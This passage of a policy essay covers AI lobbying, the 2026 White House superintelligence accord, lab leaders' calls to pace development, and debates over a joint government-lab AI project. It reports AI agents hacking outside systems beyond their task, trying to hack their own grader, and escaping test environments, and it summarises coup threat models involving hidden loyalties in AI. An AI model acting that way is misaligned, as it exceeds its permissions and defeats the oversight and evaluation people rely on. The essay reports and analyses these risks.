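The company argues that exports keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that a ban would give the market to Chinese chip makers. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese labs are short of advanced chips and that selling them more would shrink the American lead. Anthropic supports the controls and has lobbied on them. Its position fits its stated concerns about security, but it also gains if Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

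Nvidia has had some success. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in the sales. Democrats have opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approvals, and WilmerHale expects them to ask whether industry pressure played a part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that smugglers had taken its advanced chips to China, according to a summary published alongside the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

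Nvidia had pressed for the H200 decision and most obviously benefited from it, so its lobbying probably mattered more here than Leading the Future's spending did in Congress. Trump also wanted the revenue and better trade relations with China, which could also explain the decision. Whatever the reason, the administration cited competition with China as a reason to override state laws in the same month that it approved advanced chip sales to Chinese companies.

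### How far the money went

Leading the Future's donors clearly pressed for an override of state AI laws and had a great deal to gain from it, but they have changed little so far. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws before Leading the Future existed, and Congress did not pass an override in the network's first fifteen months. Trump's order helped the industry, and Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' donations to his inauguration bought them influence over policy. But he opposed regulation in most industries, so he would probably have signed a similar order without their money.

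The method that succeeded for Fairshake in 2024 worked less well for AI, probably because voters cared more about AI. Few voters had strong views about cryptocurrency, so a legislator could please that industry with little risk of losing votes. By the autumn of 2026, many voters had heard about a data center near their home or worried about losing their job to AI, which gave them a reason to vote against candidates who sided with the industry. The AI industry also faced well-funded opponents, whereas the critics of defense contractors in the 1990s mostly lacked money.

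It is harder to tell how many legislators avoided AI legislation for fear of being targeted as Bores was, because bills that are never introduced leave no record. The members who won safe seats with Leading the Future's help will also be voting on AI for years, during which the public may pay less attention to the issue.

For now, the most likely obstacle to a strict federal law is Trump's veto, not the super PACs. But if he and the Democrats cannot agree on a national law, the state laws will stay in force, the outcome Leading the Future's donors spent their money to prevent.

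## The 2026 White House accord and the labs' calls for a slower pace

While the two election networks fought over state laws, the heads of several frontier labs asked for limits on how fast they could improve their own products. No arms maker in the historical cases had made such a request. President Trump preferred to let the companies regulate themselves, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any such limits.

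### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers wanted governments to have the means to slow development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

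Amodei went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet.

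Like the missile gap forecasts, this prediction is hard for outsiders to check. It could also help Anthropic commercially, because an executive who says AI may soon be able to seize the internet is telling investors how powerful it is. However, the evidence for this danger is better than the evidence for the Soviet missile force was in 1960. The break-in happened, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is much less certain.

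He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors are legally risky.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

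Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. In his view, the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

Within nine hours, three rivals had supported Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed more work. The four men may not have meant the same thing by a slower pace.

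### What the companies signed

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI.

The signers declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

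1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

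The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to Mascellino, they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The third layer resembles Amodei's plan for outside evaluators, but none of the four limits how fast a company may develop its models. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the four layers do not require it to publish the findings or give them to the government. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's directors decide what to do. By contrast, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety plans and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

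Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) concludes that Sacks considered the job done. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, also welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves other questions open.

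### The government's reasons

On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since the labs know far more about their models than federal officials do and can change their procedures faster than Congress can change the law.

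Sacks has given the most detailed reasons. In September he argued that if American labs slowed down, adversaries without such worries would catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in favor of the companies it is supposed to govern.

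Sacks repeated the charge in November, when Amodei proposed a law requiring tests and audits. In a post quoted in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small companies that build custom models for businesses. If complying with the law cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, but 50 percent for a start-up that takes in $100 million.

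Whether a law would have this effect depends on which companies it covers. If it applied only to developers of the most capable models, the start-up would pay nothing. But some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, so Congress might come under pressure to extend the rules to them. Sacks's objection is a much better reason to draft the law narrowly than to have no law.

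### How far China limits a slowdown

Amodei agrees with Sacks that there is a limit to how much American labs can slow down. If they gave up more than their lead over Chinese developers, he wrote in September, Chinese projects would "pull ahead" and seriously endanger national security. If the lead is nine months, for example, American labs can lose about nine months of progress before Chinese developers catch up. They could gain more time by persuading China to slow down too, or by making it harder for Chinese labs to advance.

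Amodei favors both talks with China on safety and strict controls on chip exports. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports to tighten those controls. China may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold back its industry. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses while they were competing in almost everything else.

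Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with President Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). His administration did agree with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. Without an agreement with China, American labs can slow down only by using up their lead.

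### The appeals of November 30

Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law on frontier AI. The law would require risk assessments, tests, audits, and outside evaluators inside the labs. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the government control the pace of the most advanced work. VandeHei and Allen report that the government could block the training or release of a model under this law.

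Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. A lab that needs four months to build each model could finish six in two years without the wait, but only three if all work stopped for 90 days after each one. Engineers could keep working with the older model during the wait, however, so the slowdown would be smaller than that.

Such a limit would also be hard to define. The technology writer Ben Lorica, who is skeptical of new regulation, asks whether it would cover a coding assistant that improves part of the training process, or an AI agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he considers it more practical, at least in principle, to require labs to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but he asks who would decide that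 a model is safe enough. Amodei's waiting period has the advantage of depending on a date, but regulators would still have to decide when a model counts as new, and a lab could try to avoid the wait by calling a new model an update.

Other leaders made appeals around the same time. Altman and Brockman proposed that labs share limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and that each lab prove its safeguards before passing the next threshold. They warned that even well-designed AI might be "beyond our control" if it were far beyond human understanding. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said regulation was necessary.

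The table compares the positions of the five labs that signed the accord. It uses the accord, the statements in Berkowitz and in VandeHei and Allen, and the parts of Amodei's second essay that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Lab | What it or its leaders would accept | What they oppose or have left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A law with audits, embedded evaluators, a 60- to 90-day wait and government power to block models | Opposes a general pause, a broad override of state laws and any weakening of liability for harm |
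| OpenAI | Shared limits on AI's abilities, with proof of safeguards at each threshold | Where the thresholds should be |
| Google DeepMind | A global pact to keep humans in control | The details of a slower pace, which Hassabis said needed work |
| xAI | The accord; Musk also supported Amodei's September essay | Which legal limits Musk would support |
| Meta | The accord's voluntary controls | Whether it would accept a legal limit on pace |

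Anthropic has therefore made much more specific demands than the other labs. A promise to keep humans in control is easy to support at first, but it becomes harder to support when someone proposes a rule that would delay a particular model.

### Sincerity, self-interest and the race

Publicly calling for limits requires little sacrifice from a lab, so the best evidence of the labs' sincerity is what they have given up. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule, delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and began working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI postponed its plan to sell shares to the public, and Altman said the company could do its safety work better while private. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause is weaker evidence, because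 a company might take the same step after any serious security failure. OpenAI's earlier two-week pause, announced in August, covered only some of its training.

Amodei has also argued for AI regulation since at least 2023, well before the present dispute. Even Dave Karpf, a critic who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei's concern is genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf nevertheless argues that all of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already runs many of the tests it wants the government to require of others. It also leads the race, so a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help preserve its position. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

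Karpf also doubts that the embedded evaluators would remain independent. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there. Evaluators paid a fraction of what the Anthropic employees around them earn would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company, creating another revolving door. Amodei's November proposal answers part of this objection by making the evaluators a legal requirement. It would also reduce Anthropic's control over what it discloses. Amodei acknowledged in September that although the company's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, it is still "choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

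Other parts of the plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for one lenient national law that shielded it from state rules and lawsuits. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas, and he would keep AI companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Labs that trail Anthropic also endorsed a slower pace, though it might make catching up harder. The large labs could still benefit as a group if the rules discouraged new competitors.

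Fear of regulation is another self-interested motive that could explain the appeals. When Amodei published his first essay, the midterm elections were 52 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose. This motive fits the timing of the September endorsements better than that of the November ones, which came after the elections, although Democrats had by then won control of the next Congress.

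The labs' conduct is the strongest evidence against taking their appeals at face value. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and the organizers of a November statement by the Center for AI Safety held this against the company. Anthropic also kept preparing to sell shares while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Its leaked prospectus described how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies selling shares must disclose serious risks to investors.

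OpenAI has a similar record. On the day of the accord, while its pause was still in force, it introduced products designed to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. According to Basu, The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Brockman, who signed both the accord and the November appeal, had been one of the main donors to the campaign for light regulation.

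Each lab might prefer that every lab slow down rather than none. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers while the others continue, so it has a reason to keep going and ask the government to restrain them all. Amodei accepts that Anthropic speeds up the field by staying ahead. He defends this as a "race to the top", in which a leading company can draw others toward safer practices. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter limits than Amodei, replies that Anthropic is also drawing the others into a faster race to superintelligence, and that its standards are still far too low.

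This pressure probably explains most of the gap between what the labs say and what they do, including why Anthropic would delay a model by six weeks but not by a year. It is a weaker excuse for dismissing safety warnings, which OpenAI could have acted on without waiting for its rivals. The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Anthropic, because Amodei has asked for specific rules that would restrict his own company. A better test will be whether the labs' lobbyists support those rules when Congress considers a bill containing them.

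### Who resisted which limits

In the autumn of 2026, the labs' leaders asked for a legal limit on the pace of frontier development, and most of the open resistance came from the White House and its advisers. This reverses the usual accusation against arms makers, that they resist restraint. Some people outside the labs did have money at stake. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells more chips when the labs build faster, sat beside Trump at the signing, and Sacks invests in technology companies. But there is no sign that either man's business interests determined Trump's position, and Trump had pushed back on new AI safety rules before the labs made their appeals.

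Congress would probably not have passed a limit by December even if the labs had said nothing, and Trump could have vetoed one. But he called the companies to the White House for the accord after their leaders had warned of losing control of AI, and after a series of security failures that also worried voters. Without the warnings, the administration might have done even less. However, the signatures also let Trump and Sacks argue that the companies were dealing with the problem, while some legislators were begging the speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Amodei could have refused to sign such a weak document, although the other five companies would probably have signed without him.

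The labs' position looks more like that of the older contractors when the proposal is to halt AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Trump also wants the United States to stay ahead, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei telling him at the White House that if they worked together "we can win safely". Amodei and Trump disagree about how much the government should do to make AI safe, but neither wants to stop building it.

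## The case for a government-lab alliance, and how labs differ from contractors

Some writers make serious arguments that the US government and the leading labs should build the most powerful AI systems together. That would be a much closer alliance than the Pentagon's current contracts create.

### The case for a joint project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such an alliance in 2024. He predicts in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government project will take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete. He thinks the government could form a joint venture with the labs and the cloud computing companies without nationalizing the labs, and that the relationship might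 resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

His most concrete argument concerns theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to develop it. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence services that had made those weights their main target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Outsiders cannot fully check that claim because the public version is redacted, but there is better evidence that the labs' defenses were weak. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reviewed the companies and found that none met the third level, which would probably stop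 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth level.

Aschenbrenner also argues that an elected government should command a technology this dangerous. Courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American armed forces for two centuries. The labs' own governance, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days.

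This is a good reason not to leave such power with Altman or Elon Musk, but a government can also control private companies by law, as it does with nuclear power plants. Aschenbrenner replies that regulators would be too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and someone has to decide whether to delay a training run for three months, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the last model.

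Finally, he thinks a joint project could "spend some of our lead" on safety. Suppose three American labs are a month apart and the nearest Chinese developer is nine months behind the leader. If the leading lab stops for three months to study a fault, both its American rivals will pass it. If the three labs had merged, they could stop for three months and still be six months ahead of the Chinese developer.

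Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants to include allied governments too. In his plan, the United States would lead a partnership of democracies and companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter with Lockheed Martin. Allies would share the cost, and they already control parts of the chip supply chain that the United States needs. He thinks rivals would fear such a project less, because an American president would struggle to plan a surprise attack without the partners noticing.

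Belfield ranks an allied project above a purely national or private one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project first only for security, and private projects first only for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. He also admits that the F-35 program became notorious for delays and overspending.

### The Genesis Mission

The government's largest joint program with the AI industry, the Genesis Mission, is much more modest. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that described the country as being in a race for "global technology dominance" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, leads the program and aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025).

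The Genesis Mission costs about $5 billion, with contributions from several agencies (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). Its first-year group has 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Twelve of the larger awards totaled $159 million, an average of about $13 million each (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

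Arms makers expect the government to pay them, but the Genesis Mission's suppliers are also contributing to it. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, and scientists who learn to work with one lab's model may later pay to use it.

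The program doesn't merge the labs or put their models under government command, so it is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner's prediction is coming true. It could still make scientists depend on the alliance, as military grants did in the 1950s. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who runs the program, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to it. If the reports are right, researchers outside the program have a strong reason to reshape their work to fit it.

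### Why a race might defeat itself

The case for a joint project assumes that a rival would otherwise win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear power. They argue that the same assumption makes racing extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centers or the factories that make its chips before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid an attack, none of them promising. Rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might try to hide its progress, but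 the data centers are too large and use too much electricity to conceal. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, more likely to end in war.

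Katzke and Futerman also expect that a race would make the technology harder to control. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, but the faster it improved, the less time researchers would have to check whether their safety methods still worked.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a situation in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country will hold back. The average results are then:

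holding back = 10*p*

racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever the chance that the other side will also hold back is above one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 points, holding back would be better only if the other side were more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10 points, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

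The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore mostly about how bad it would be to win alone. He thinks a democracy with a clear lead could win safely, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for giving up their own projects. Katzke and Futerman think the winner might lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he never properly considers a pause and is too pessimistic about working with other countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

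*The Manhattan Trap* is weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. In 2026, however, the labs sell the same families of models to businesses and armed forces, and they train new ones in data centers that also serve ordinary customers. Inspectors could count chips but would find it much harder to determine what they were used for.

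### Whether one project would be safer than several

The research institute Forethought asks the narrower question of whether Western countries should combine their labs even if they mean to stay ahead. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do most of what people can. It concludes that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, but describes this as a very uncertain guess.

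A merger would reduce competition between American labs, but regulation could do some of that too, and the government could improve security at several labs without combining them. A merger would also pool the labs' chips and might lengthen the lead over China, unless China responded with a merger of its own. The most important objection is that if Congress had created the project to beat China, officials might find it politically harder to stop at a dangerous moment, even with a longer lead. In that case, nobody in charge would order the three-month pause that Aschenbrenner gives as an example.

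Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Competing labs have the expertise to examine each other's systems and a commercial reason to expose faults. If there were only one project, most of the people who could detect wrongdoing would work for it.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, two of the institute's researchers, describe the worst outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden. Seizing power today requires the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this protection. A leader might openly make the systems loyal to himself, insiders might secretly build in a loyalty that testers miss, or a small group might keep the best systems for its own use. The paper recommends rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the systems for several branches of government.

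Aschenbrenner has the same fear about the heads of private labs, so he and Forethought disagree mainly about which danger is greater. A government project would reduce the danger from a reckless chief executive but increase the danger from a reckless president. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which takes no side on whether to centralize, warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving the labs as they are.

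### Sales, suppliers and staff

Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin is reassuring only if labs would behave like contractors, and they differ from contractors in several ways. Lockheed Martin's sales figure comes from its annual report for 2024. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, estimates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. The investment plans come from an October 2026 article in Fortune.

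| | Large contractors | Frontier labs and their backers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to government | Lockheed Martin: 73% to the US government, including 65% to the Pentagon | OpenAI and Anthropic: at most 0.2% from the Pentagon contracts of 2025 |
| Capital spending | Lockheed Martin: about $1.7 billion in 2024 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: up to about $740 billion planned for 2026 |
| Number of suppliers | One builder of tanks, three of tactical missiles | Four labs with similar contracts; eight companies with agreements for classified networks |
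| Jobs | Factories and subcontractors in most states | Researchers in a few cities; data centers with few permanent staff |
| Staff's other options | Fewer buyers for specialized weapons skills | Many rivals and investors |
| Judging the product | The Pentagon sets requirements and tests against them | Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it |

The 0.2 percent figure is based on the contract ceilings. Each lab could earn up to $200 million over two years, so OpenAI and Anthropic together could earn at most $200 million a year before the Pentagon cut Anthropic off. Lockheed Martin, by comparison, gets about 65 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon. The labs may have other government customers, but those would have to spend far more to change the comparison.

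A monopsony buyer is powerful because its supplier has no other customer. Lockheed cannot sell a stealth fighter to an airline, and it needs the government's permission to sell one abroad. The Pentagon can therefore demand design changes and inspect the company's costs. OpenAI has more than a billion users and can sell them much the same model it sells to the armed forces. If the Pentagon asked a lab with $50 billion in revenue for a change that would drive away 1 percent of its other business, the lab would lose $500 million a year to protect a contract worth at most $100 million. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, as saying that in Silicon Valley her department was "not even an important minority buyer".

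Judging by the same figures, labs seem to have less reason than arms makers to lobby for military spending. Lockheed's income depends on the defense budget, whereas a lab gains or loses far more from rules on safety, copyright, electricity and exports. An alliance's members might therefore care much more about whether the government regulates AI than about how many weapons the Pentagon buys.

The government can also refuse the labs permits and export licenses, and it may be able to use the Defense Production Act to make them accept contracts, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's penalties could cost it many times the value of its contract. But the labs also have leverage over the government that Lockheed never had. Belfield points out that technology companies make up about a third of the value of America's main stock index,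 and that no administration would want to crash the market by stripping them of their profits from AI. That gives officials a reason to protect the labs even if the Pentagon buys nothing from them.

Some military technology companies fall between labs and contractors. Palantir became profitable in 2022 thanks to its growing military work, and its Maven system now has long-term Pentagon funding. The Bulletin reports that private investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Like Lockheed's shareholders, these investors need the Pentagon to keep buying if they are to earn a return.

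Researchers' freedom to leave is a check on the labs, but a limited one. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the Pentagon's demands during its dispute with Anthropic, but Google and OpenAI still agreed to work on classified networks that spring. Leaving would also become harder in a joint project. Aschenbrenner expects its researchers to accept constant monitoring, windowless secure rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". Belfield thinks such rules would make it difficult to recruit and keep staff. These measures would protect models from spies, but they would also weaken one of the few checks that labs have and arms makers mostly lack.

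### Jobs, donations and votes in Congress

Whether the labs' lack of factories matters depends on how much local jobs influence Congress, which political scientists have studied mainly through votes on weapons. *The ABM Issue in the Senate* (1974), by Robert Bernstein and William Anthony, found that senators' general political views predicted their votes on missile defense from 1968 to 1970 much better than the economic benefits to their states did. James Lindsay's *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990) reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons.

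Donations also seem to have less effect than critics suppose. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly forty studies of campaign contributions and legislators' votes on a range of issues. In about three-quarters of the results, the money had no statistically detectable effect or the votes went against the donors. These weak results are more convincing because companies favor politicians who already agree with them, so a simple comparison will tend to exaggerate the effect of donations.

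Defense jobs appear to matter more politically in districts with few other sources of work. Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) finds that members of Congress from areas that rely heavily on defense money, often rural ones, give more support to military spending. Closing a weapons plant could hurt a small town's economy more than a large city's, where the plant is one employer among thousands.

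These findings are compatible. A vote on a famous missile attracts national attention, so members follow their party and beliefs. Adding money for one more submarine attracts less, so a shipyard can have more influence. Roll-call studies miss much of this influence because committees often settle such matters before the full chamber votes. Members with factories at home also helped to save the V-22 Osprey.

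AI companies have less of this local support. The largest labs employ most of their people in or near a few cities that already have other industries, and many voters oppose the data centers. Government programs could spread the benefits more widely. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports grant applications from all fifty states. If universities and laboratories in most states came to rely on these grants, those states' representatives in Congress would have a reason to defend the program, though not necessarily to oppose safety rules for AI labs.

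### Favors among allies and distrust of the state

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, offers a theory of how such separate interests can produce a policy that none of them wanted. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he asks why some great powers expanded until their neighbors united against them. He argues that small, well-organized groups each wanted one expensive policy. Each group gained a great deal from its own policy and paid only part of the cost, so the groups supported one another's demands.

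His clearest example is Germany before 1914. The navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. The army wanted a plan for rapid attack, which threatened France. Few of these groups wanted to confront all three countries at once, but Germany did so because each group got what it asked for. The groups justified these policies by claiming that Germany was surrounded and had to strike first, and later leaders came to believe these claims.

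An American AI coalition could make similar trades. Labs might get relief from state laws, the Pentagon might get models without usage limits, chip makers might get looser export rules, and universities might get research money. China might then think the US government was removing every limit on a military technology, although each party had asked for only one thing. But the trade would not be easy to arrange, because Anthropic wants strict export controls and Nvidia wants loose ones. Snyder also expects democracies to correct themselves better than imperial Germany did, because voters harmed by a policy can remove the government.

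Aaron Friedberg of Princeton University identifies another limit on such coalitions, Americans' distrust of government power. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell had feared that permanent danger would turn countries into "garrison states" run by specialists in violence. Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that this distrust kept the United States from becoming one during the Cold War. Opposition to high taxes held down military budgets, and Congress rejected President Harry Truman's plan for universal military training. Unlike the Soviet government, the US government never planned the whole economy for war.

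The same distrust helped create the contractors. Before the Second World War, the armed services designed and built many weapons in their own arsenals and shipyards. Private companies and their supporters in Congress attacked these as unfair government competition, and most of the work moved to industry. Americans thus avoided concentrating power in the government partly by building up another concentration of power, in companies with their own money and lobbyists.

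For AI, this tradition of distrusting the state could block both a government takeover of the labs and laws to restrain them. Trump's preference for letting companies police themselves fits it well. The tradition therefore protects better against Aschenbrenner's project than against a looser alliance in which the government pays, praises and protects the labs without controlling them.

### How an alliance could weaken restraint, step by step

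These arguments suggest a path by which an alliance could move policy away from restraint, along with ways to interrupt it.

1. The government comes to depend on the labs. Agencies build their intelligence, planning and research around particular models until replacing one takes many months. Congress could require agencies to keep several suppliers and pay for government scientists who can test models themselves.

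2. Secrecy spreads from the models to the arguments about them. To keep out spies, the labs and the government limit who may see the best systems and the evidence about Chinese ones. Belfield notes that such secrecy contributed to the bomber and missile gaps. He recommends open debate within the project, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. Agencies with different interests could also write rival estimates.

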